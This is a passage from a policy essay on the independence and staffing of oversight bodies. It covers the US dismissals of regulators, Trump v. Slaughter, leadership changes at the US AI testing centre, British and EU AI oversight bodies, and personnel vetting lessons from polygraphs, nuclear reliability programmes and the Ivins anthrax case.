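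The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department also lost 19% of its staff between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, and the offices were producing fewer reports, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* reports that the homeland security department's inspector general had failed to post two successive half-yearly reports. Lapses in the department's funding had hampered the office, but the law also requires the homeland security secretary to sign off the reports before they go to Congress. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, is a Trump appointee from the first term who kept his job, so an overseer can be weakened without being dismissed.

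### The privacy board and the nuclear commission

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board exists partly to check surveillance such as the FBI's searches for information about Americans. It has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. In January 2025 the White House dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican on a board that needs three members for a quorum. The board's staff could still gather figures on Section 702, but the board could not adopt findings or recommendations.

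The law gives members six-year terms but does not specify whether a president can cut them short. Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May 2025 a district judge ruled in their favour, reasoning that a board meant to criticise the executive could not do so if the president could dismiss its members at will. An appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case.

US law explicitly allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for certain faults. On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair, without alleging any of them. Three months later another Democratic commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators that he could lose his job any day for reasons unknown. Nobody has shown that he or his colleagues changed a vote because of this, but the commission was then deciding how to rewrite its safety rules on a timetable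 the president had set.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The U.S. Supreme Court settled much of the legal question in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld a rule against dismissing FTC commissioners without cause. The Court ruled against her six to three and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

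Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can use it only through subordinates, and that the president must be able to dismiss them because he is responsible for what they do. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues them in court. Roberts considered all of these executive powers, so he concluded that the FTC's members are the president's subordinates and that the president must be able to dismiss them.

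The decision covered only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is very likely among them, since it makes rules, decides cases and punishes violations. The US government's AI testing centre is part of the commerce department, and no statute gives its head a protected term. Its leadership has also changed since January 2025.

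On the same day, the Court upheld protection from dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It relied on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which it traced to the national banks of the early republic. An oversight body for a new technology would have no such history, even if the practical case for its independence were strong.

The Court left open whether presidents can directly dismiss lower officials, and the administration says they can. CBS News reported in *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* that an appeals court would consider the dismissal of two immigration judges in the autumn of 2026. In October a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, rejected the administration's claim that civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of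 powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge allowed a different immigration judge's lawsuit to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the administration wins, its claim could apply to reactor inspectors as well as the commissioners who vote on licences.

### Accountability against candour

Roberts based his argument on democracy as well as the text of the Constitution. He wrote that if one elected person controls the executive, the people know whom to thank, whom to blame and "whom to fire". In his view, officials whom a president cannot dismiss are still subject to politics, because they come to depend on Congress instead.

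Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion supports the majority with the example of William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling. Humphrey was a former congressman who had failed to win a Senate seat, and he had close ties to north-western timber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. By Gorsuch's account, party loyalty seems to have been his main qualification. Removal protection keeps people like him in office as well as neutral experts. Gorsuch also worried about the decision's consequences, since Congress might never have given such agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them.

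Opponents of the ruling argue that the public loses information when overseers are dismissed. Slaughter said the ruling lets presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority had overturned more than a century of practice without explaining why only the central bank deserved an exception.

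Roberts's argument works well for choices that everybody can see, such as how strictly to regulate mergers, but less well for hidden dangers. Voters can blame a president for ignoring cracks in a reactor only if somebody tells them about the cracks, and a president who can dismiss that person has some control over what voters know. This suggests that people who find and publish facts should have stronger protection from dismissal than people who set policy. American law may still allow that, because the Court distinguished executive power from purely investigative work done to inform Congress. A president cannot dismiss the head of the GAO, Congress's auditor, who has a 15-year term. But a body that can shut down a reactor exercises executive power, so its leaders apparently cannot have the same protection.

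Congress could instead require a commission to have a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority of votes, before it acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules would give the Senate or the minority party some leverage but would slow decisions. They may also backfire, since the quorum rule at the privacy board meant that three dismissals left the whole board unable to act.

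The power to dismiss an overseer does not guarantee control over him, either. Any president Hoover served under could legally have dismissed him. In a secret agency, a director may be safe because of what he knows about the people who could remove him.

### What protection does to performance

Direct evidence on safety regulators is scarce, and studies of other public bodies point in both directions. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared Brazilian municipalities where the governing party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. Where it lost, the new party replaced more school staff, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Because the elections were close, the municipalities were probably alike in other ways. David Lewis found that the American budget office gave lower management grades to federal programmes run by political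 appointees than to those run by career officials, though appointees and career officials also differ in experience.

The economist Brian Jacob found that weaker job protection reduced teachers' absences in Chicago by about 10% after 2004, when head teachers could easily dismiss teachers who were still on probation. Inspectors who are hard to dismiss could likewise neglect their jobs. Easier dismissal improves work when whoever has the power to dismiss wants the work done. Head teachers want teachers to turn up, but a government may not want its inspectors to find anything.

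The US justice department's Office of Professional Responsibility investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers. The Trump administration dismissed its director, and its staff fell from 29 to 16. In the year to September 2025 the office opened seven investigations, down from an average of more than 18 a year over the previous decade, while complaints rose to 1,666, the most since 2005. In Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar*, a former official said the department's watchdogs were afraid to do any oversight. The department says the office still investigates rigorously.

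Fear may not be the main cause, because many of those who left had retired or taken buyouts. An office that opened 18 investigations a year with 29 staff would be expected to open about ten with 16, and by chance it would open seven or fewer in about one year in five. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of misconduct, since some may be politically motivated. Still, far fewer cases received a full investigation, whatever the reason.

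None of these studies measures whether protected officials report more dangers, the most important question for a body that oversees a dangerous technology. A worldwide body would also lack the voters on whom Roberts's argument depends. Its member states would have the power to dismiss its head, and its biggest funders could use that power as the United States did in 2002. Making the head impossible to remove would be worse if the head turned out to be another Hoover. The tribunal's rule in the Bustani case lies between these extremes, with a fixed term that ends early only after an impartial hearing on serious misconduct. That hearing would have to come before the dismissal to protect the inspections as well as the inspector's salary, but the tribunal ruled 15 months after Bustani was dismissed.

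## Who has staffed the bodies that oversee AI?

In 2026 the US government's AI testing centre changed directors twice in three months. The centre, part of the commerce department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, under voluntary agreements with companies. Nobody has to follow its advice. It can oversee AI only because companies let it examine their models and officials sometimes act on the results, so it depends heavily on the expertise of its staff.

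### Burns, Fall and Raman

The Biden administration created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised the White House on economic policy. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office, and soon joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

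The centre now has a mandate a little like the old Atomic Energy Commission's, since it tests the industry's products inside a department that exists to promote business. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state department for this reason. But the energy department already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the centre there might only replace one conflict of interest with another.

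Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became director on Monday 20 April 2026 and left that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's anonymous sources, who said the White House had forced him out. Officials there were reportedly worried that he had worked for Anthropic, and some senior figures had not heard about his selection in advance. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

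The commerce department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in onboarding when the department chose somebody else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The accounts differ on who made the decision, but neither suggests that Burns had done anything wrong or was unable to do the job.

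His replacement, Chris Fall, had no known ties to an AI company. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, he had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the energy department, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned from CAISI after three months. A commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the department's April statement had called him the next director without mentioning a time limit.

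Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean, has been acting director since July. He had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier and still runs that agency too. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so sixteen weeks later, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November.

### Tests without published results

The centre's public role shrank during Fall's three months. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre and had told it to stop publishing its evaluations of models.

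Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role, but argued that open findings help outside researchers and that the centre's public reports on Chinese models had steered American businesses away from unsafe products. Secrecy is easier to justify for a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks, which could help attackers, than for a finding that a company's safeguards failed, which mostly embarrasses the company and any official who approved the model.

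On 24 November the centre issued a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability that people gain by using AI. The centre can still advise others on how to test models, but voters and legislators no longer see what its own tests find, so they would have trouble noticing if its staff became worse at their jobs or more obedient.

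The centre's influence on government decisions varies. In June the government blocked Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks over national security concerns. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested the models days before the block, but that its results seem to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between White House advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders.

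Once the models were offline, the centre's judgement had more influence. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already fixed the problem. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the centre and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, and that Anthropic had to do more before the models returned on 1 July. The two accounts are compatible if politicians decided whether to act and the specialists decided whether the repair was adequate. That arrangement can work well, but it leaves the specialists without a role when politicians prefer not to act.

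### Moving staff closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

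Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems in coordinating with the commerce department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. The Anthropic affair supports this argument, since the people who decided to block the models had seen little reason to consult the centre.

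If Kratsios and Cairncross did start co-managing the centre in April, it has already experienced both effects. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre needed more resources, which is useful support from a senior official. But the reported order to stop publishing had come a month earlier.

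The arrangement also ties the staff to whoever holds the White House posts. According to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*, Cairncross lost his job on 19 November, reportedly for lacking strong cybersecurity credentials. The plan for him and another official to supervise the centre's staff had become public within the previous six weeks.

The House science committee has unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and raise its budget from $10 million a year to $20 million. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not necessarily protect its director from dismissal, especially after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

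### Investors as advisers

At the start of his second term, Trump gave the leading White House roles on AI to two venture capitalists. David Sacks became the AI "czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser. AP notes that their expertise was in technology investment, not in testing models.

American law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless their agency waives the rule. As a part-time "special government employee", Sacks could keep working at his own firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him written waivers in 2025, reasoning that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings and that the rest were too small to sway him. That November The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.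 Sacks denied any conflict, and the White House defended him.

An official who sells an asset no longer gains from it, whereas a waiver leaves the interest in place and relies on someone's judgement that it won't matter. In this case, that person worked for the president who had appointed Sacks. Small stakes in several hundred firms may have little effect on decisions about any one of them while giving their owner a considerable interest in light regulation for all of them.

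The two men's record on oversight is mixed. Krishnan was on the team that persuaded Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the government examine their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*. An investor who knows the companies may be better placed to get such an agreement than a career official. In May the commerce department removed its web page about the agreements without explanation, Transformer reports.

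Both men had left their White House posts by the summer. Sacks moved to the president's council of science and technology advisers, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Ryan Baasch, an economic official who had worked with both, as carrying on their approach. Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI's risks, so Sacks may help write it.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's work on AI and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* profiles three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who runs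 the government's personnel office and was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. All four trained as lawyers, and none made a career in AI research.

The Force is due to report within 120 days on AI's risks and the government's role. It is a coordinating group, not a regulator, so its members may not need to know how to test a model, but they do need someone to explain what the tests mean. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that choosing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

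Biden's advisers also faced complaints about conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in 2021 and 2022, had used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the recruits had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Such ties are less direct than holding shares, since someone can take a donor's money and gain nothing when the donor's investments rise, but they might still affect which candidates an adviser knows and trusts.

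### The British institute and the European office

Britain's AI Security Institute also has no power to block a model, but it has far more money than the American centre and more than three times as many staff. According to AP, the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer includes a government technology loan, which brings the American centre's total to $15 million in 2026, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

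Some of that money goes on salaries. In 2025 the British institute advertised research posts at between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority, with a special allowance for technical talent making up a large part of the total. The top figure is far more than a British civil servant of similar rank would normally earn, but leading AI companies pay several times as much. The Danish experiments suggest that this gap could help to deter people who mainly want money.

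Despite its funding, the institute still recruits from the industry. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large AI models or safety tools for them. Civil servants may need permission to take a new job for up to two years after leaving if they were senior, and usually for one year if they were not. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them.

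The British institute is also close to those in power. Leung advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, these connections help explain the institute's influence across government. This is the best available evidence for the American administration's argument. However, Leung still holds a post at the institute while bringing its findings to the prime minister, which is different from moving its leaders out.

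OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This could be because the British institute has more staff and money, or because a rule keeps the American findings secret.

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine companies that make general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but not all of them worked on safety, because it also promotes AI research and adoption. Congress ended a similar combination of regulation and promotion for nuclear power in 1974.

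The AI Office hired many of its technical specialists on fixed-term contracts at the Commission's ordinary pay rates, which started at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances in 2024. Few experienced engineers at AI companies would take the job for that pay alone. For two years after leaving, EU officials must declare any new job, and the Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests. Senior officials may not lobby their former colleagues in the first year.

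The EU's office has to judge the most complicated products, yet it pays its staff less generously than the British institute, which can only advise. The office gained the power to fine model makers in August 2026, too recently for anybody to know whether it can keep staff who understand the evidence.

### What studies of AI capture have counted

Staff movement is only one way for AI companies to influence the people who oversee them. For an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. They mentioned influence over the media in seven, and also in seven cultural capture through status, the process that Kwak described among bank regulators. Staff movement was not among these six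 most common answers.

The interviews record what experts worried about. They took place before Trump's second term, while the American institute was only months old and had few former employees. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) went further and coded 249 instances of industry influence into 27 mechanisms, only some of which involve the movement of people. That averages about nine instances per mechanism, so the rarer mechanisms must rest on very few.

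A tally like this gives every event equal weight, so a lobbyist's meeting might count as much as the appointment of the president's chief AI adviser, who can affect hundreds of later decisions. The studies give stronger support to the claim that hiring rules would leave many routes of influence open than to the claim that staff movement matters little. Neither study measures how much policy changed as a result, which Carpenter and Moss would require before calling it capture.

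### What it costs to exclude people from industry

Burns's removal shows why AI oversight bodies are hard to staff well, even for people with good intentions. Most of the people who know how to build and test the most advanced models work, or have worked, for the few companies that make them. Rejecting them avoids an obvious conflict of interest but also excludes most of the expertise. A small sample of people whose appointments or departures attracted press attention shows how much expertise and conflicts of interest overlap.

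| Person | Before | Role in government | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | First director of the testing centre | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then his own research non-profit | The centre's head of AI safety | OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, then Anthropic | The centre's director for four days | Not reported |
| Chris Fall | Energy department, then MITRE | The centre's director for three months | Not reported |
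| Dean Ball | Policy research | White House AI adviser | OpenAI, after a gap |

Christiano's case shows that a conflict of interest can arise both when someone moves from an AI company into government and when they move the other way. Before he joined the government, he led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his government job as designing and running tests of advanced models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

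It is unclear whether Christiano had left the government by then. The OpenAI Foundation described his post at the centre in the present tense, while Axios wrote in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he had "served" there. If the two roles overlapped, American law would have required him to stay out of any government decision that affected OpenAI's finances, unless he had a waiver. His new role includes a seat on the committee that supervises OpenAI's safety practices, so his expertise may still serve the public, though no longer under the government's control.

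There was less reason to worry about Burns than about someone who still had a financial interest. Ball, who had advised the Trump White House, said Burns gave up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the post, and called his removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". Two months later, Ball took a job at OpenAI (Page 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

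Giving up shares does not remove every bias. The SEC accountants whom Toynbee and her colleagues studied had no financial stake either, but they missed more errors in their former employers' work. Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI, but then the director of a testing centre could not have judged two of the most important companies it tests. A deputy with no similar history could have taken those decisions, but would be hard to find in a field this small.

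If the Post's sources were right, though, the White House objected to one company that was in a dispute with the administration, not to industry ties in general. It had appointed two investors, and Christiano did not lose his post over his years at OpenAI. This kind of screening selects for factional loyalty, and it would exclude the most independent candidates along with those with conflicts of interest.

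The removal may also affect who applies next. In a made-up example, an engineer who must give up $2 million in shares to take a four-year government post loses $500,000 for each year of service. If there is an even chance of dismissal in the first week, the expected service falls to about two years and the cost doubles to about $1 million a year. This risk would most deter the people with the most to lose by leaving industry, who are often the best qualified. It would matter much less to people with a comfortable company job waiting for them.

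Kratsios told the House committee that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed bringing them in for "tours of duty". This would give the centre current knowledge while limiting how much pay the recruits give up. But it would also make the revolving door part of the job, since nearly every visiting expert would expect to return to a company that the centre tests, or to one of its rivals. The SEC accountants' old loyalties faded over the years, and short tours might not leave enough time for that.

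Paying staff enough to stay longer would reduce both problems, but the centre's present budget leaves little room for it. If each employee cost $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Academics and independent testing firms could also provide expertise, but AP notes that the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested an industry-led body instead. Such a body would find experts easily but would struggle to keep them independent.

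## Can better selection keep unsuitable people out?

The one visible objection to Collin Burns was his years at Anthropic. Most of what would make someone unsuitable for an oversight body does not appear on a CV, so employers look for it by investigating and testing applicants. They can also change how they choose, or change what they offer so that different people apply.

### Ten spies among 10,000

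American federal agencies give polygraph tests to tens of thousands of people a year, hoping to find spies and other security risks among staff and applicants. An examiner asks questions while a machine records heart rate and other bodily responses, then judges from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, with sponsorship from the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

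The review committee imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, taking a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. An agency can adjust such a test to fail more or fewer people.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

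Suppose an agency employs 10 spies and 9,990 loyal staff. On the polygraph's sensitive setting, 80% of spies fail and 16% of loyal employees do, so about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. On the strict setting, a spy is about 50 times as likely to fail as a loyal employee, but most spies pass. To catch eight spies and be right about half the people it accused, the agency would need a test that wrongly failed only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, his statement to the press as the committee's chair, Fienberg (2002) rejected both settings and called the polygraph a "blunt instrument".

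Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they usually have a more accurate test for the people who screen positive, and no such test exists for spies. The committee therefore thought that a failed polygraph should at most trigger an investigation and never decide somebody's career. It also doubted the polygraph's accuracy in screening. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and the only field study of pre-employment screening was flawed. A trained spy may also be able to control the responses that the machine records.

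Screening works better when the fault is common. Suppose that one applicant in twenty is unsuitable, and that the test detects this as well as it was assumed to detect spying. In a pool of 10,000, the sensitive setting would fail 400 of the 500 unsuitable applicants and 1,520 sound ones. Rejecting everyone who failed would cut the unsuitable share of recruits from 5% to 1.2%. In the staffing model, the long-run share of unsuitable staff falls only from 13.6% to 10.2%, because the job still corrupts 1% of sound staff a year. The employer would also turn away one sound applicant in six, which is a smaller problem for a police force than for a body that needs reactor physicists.

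The polygraph may still be useful as a threat. The NSA employee who had looked up his girlfriend's number admitted it because he was due to take a test. The threat depends on people believing that the polygraph works, and the committee warned that officials who also believe this may neglect other precautions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while at the FBI, avoided posts that would have required one, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014).

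### Certified to handle nuclear weapons

The US military vets its nuclear staff continually instead of relying on one test. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, the material inside them, or the systems for commanding them. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) lists nine requirements. The person must be a US citizen, hold a security clearance that investigators renew every five years, and be qualified for the post. The commander checks their reliability before they start and interviews them in person. Someone reviews their personnel file, and a clinician examines them. Colleagues and superiors must then keep watching for trouble. The person must also show the right character and competence, including allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward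 nuclear weapons".

Commanders can remove people for drug or alcohol misuse, crimes, debts they will not pay, unexplained wealth, mental disorders or breaches of security. Yearly figures in Abrams (1991), *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, add up to about 66,000 removals between 1975 and 1990, while the number of certified staff fell from about 120,000 to 67,000. Commanders removed between 4% and 5% of these staff a year until 1983 and about 3% afterwards. Drugs accounted for 30% of removals, and mental, physical or character traits for 20%. Abrams attributes most of the decline to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

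Commanders removed 1,900 people from nuclear posts in 1990, but nobody knows how many unstable people they missed, so the figure doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that at least that many were in the nuclear forces at any one time. His account of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State is better evidence that commanders missed people. In 1989 and 1990, a certified marine there shot himself in a guard tower, and two certified technicians from its missile submarines committed murders. One of the technicians, Shyam Drizpaul, drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors had heard about none of this.

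The programme also seems to have excluded many people without lasting cause. In 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards whom it had earlier removed or refused, and found 2,628 (83%) eligible. Some had recovered from a medical problem, so not all the exclusions were mistakes. An earlier review found that frequent, intrusive inspections made nuclear units focus more on preparing for inspectors than on the reliability of their people.

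In the staffing model, a programme like this lowers *a*, the unsuitable share of recruits, and raises *d*, the rate at which unsuitable staff leave. But it screens mainly for instability, addiction and disloyalty, and an inspector who favours the industry or an analyst who reads a former partner's messages may have none of these problems. Requiring a positive attitude makes sense for people who must launch missiles, but an oversight body that did the same might exclude the sceptics it most needs. In the Energy Department's parallel programme, doubts about loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally accounted for under 5% of each year's removals between 1992 and 2000, according to the department's *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, and most of the rest were administrative.

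Programmes like these depend on colleagues speaking up. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insider sabotage of computer systems, in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or coworkers. The figure alone doesn't show that more reporting would help, because it leaves out people who worried a colleague and then did nothing wrong. If there are many of them, acting on every report would produce false alarms, as the polygraph does. Bunn and Sagan also report that guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded, non-nuclear sites.

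### What the vetting of Bruce Ivins missed

In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The Department of Justice concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He took his own life in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes security reviews of the laboratory that found poorly controlled stocks of pathogens and new staff who worked with them before their background checks were complete. Other people may therefore have had easier access to the anthrax than investigators assumed.

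Ivins's case is relevant to vetting whether or not he was guilty, because he had a long history of mental illness and, by his therapist's account, of homicidal threats and plans. A panel made up mainly of psychiatrists read his medical records with a federal judge's permission and reported in 2011 that disqualifying information had been "readily available in the medical record" (quoted in Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*). On clearance forms, Ivins put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked what he meant. Therapists sent letters that should have raised concern, but officials did not read them because they were long and hard to decipher, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

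In findings that Lake (2012) reprints in a blog post, the panel blamed several people besides Ivins. Ivins left important things out of his own reports, and investigators neither followed up the inconsistencies nor asked for his records, although he had signed waivers that allowed it. His last psychiatrist recommended committing him to hospital as a danger to himself and others, but still maintained that he should have full access to anthrax. The panel advised that clinicians who have never treated an employee should judge whether that employee is fit for duty.

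It is doubtful that disqualifying Ivins would have kept him from anthrax before the attacks, although the panel thought it would have. David Franz, a former commander of the laboratory, recalled that researchers then needed no clearance to work with such agents, because the country guarded secret information more closely than dangerous material (WUSF, 2008). The clearest failures of vetting came later. The army gave Ivins a clearance in September 2004 and did not have to reinvestigate him periodically until 2009, according to CBS News. He lost access to the anthrax strain used in the letters only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house.

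Since 2002, Congress has required anyone who works with listed pathogens to pass a security check against federal databases every five years. The check bars people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, people a court has committed to a mental institution, and some others. Ivins had sought treatment voluntarily, so he kept his access for five more years.

In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory board, advised against extending nuclear-style vetting to every laboratory with dangerous pathogens. It found little evidence that psychological and similar assessments could predict who would misuse a pathogen. It feared that the most talented young scientists would choose other fields, and that isolating those who remained might increase the danger.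 Under 1% of applicants had failed the existing check, which the board took as a sign that universities were already screening well. The low rate could equally mean that the check covers things few scientists have done. Nobody had briefed the board on what the Ivins investigation had revealed about vetting, which was a serious gap in its evidence.

A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion, which Culp (2013) criticised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The government nonetheless partly followed the panel's advice. Rules issued in 2012 require laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess each worker's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Each laboratory runs its own programme, with help from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*.

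### Asking about honesty, or watching for it

Ivins's forms show the weakness of asking people about themselves. Applicants can see which answer the employer wants, and the least honest are the most willing to give it. The public employees in five countries who described themselves as devoted to public service cheated as much as the others. Commercial integrity tests, which cover attitudes to theft or past misconduct, do predict some later behaviour. But when Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled the research in 2012, they found that the tests predicted behaviour less well than earlier reviews had reported, and less well still in studies by people with no tie to the tests' publishers.

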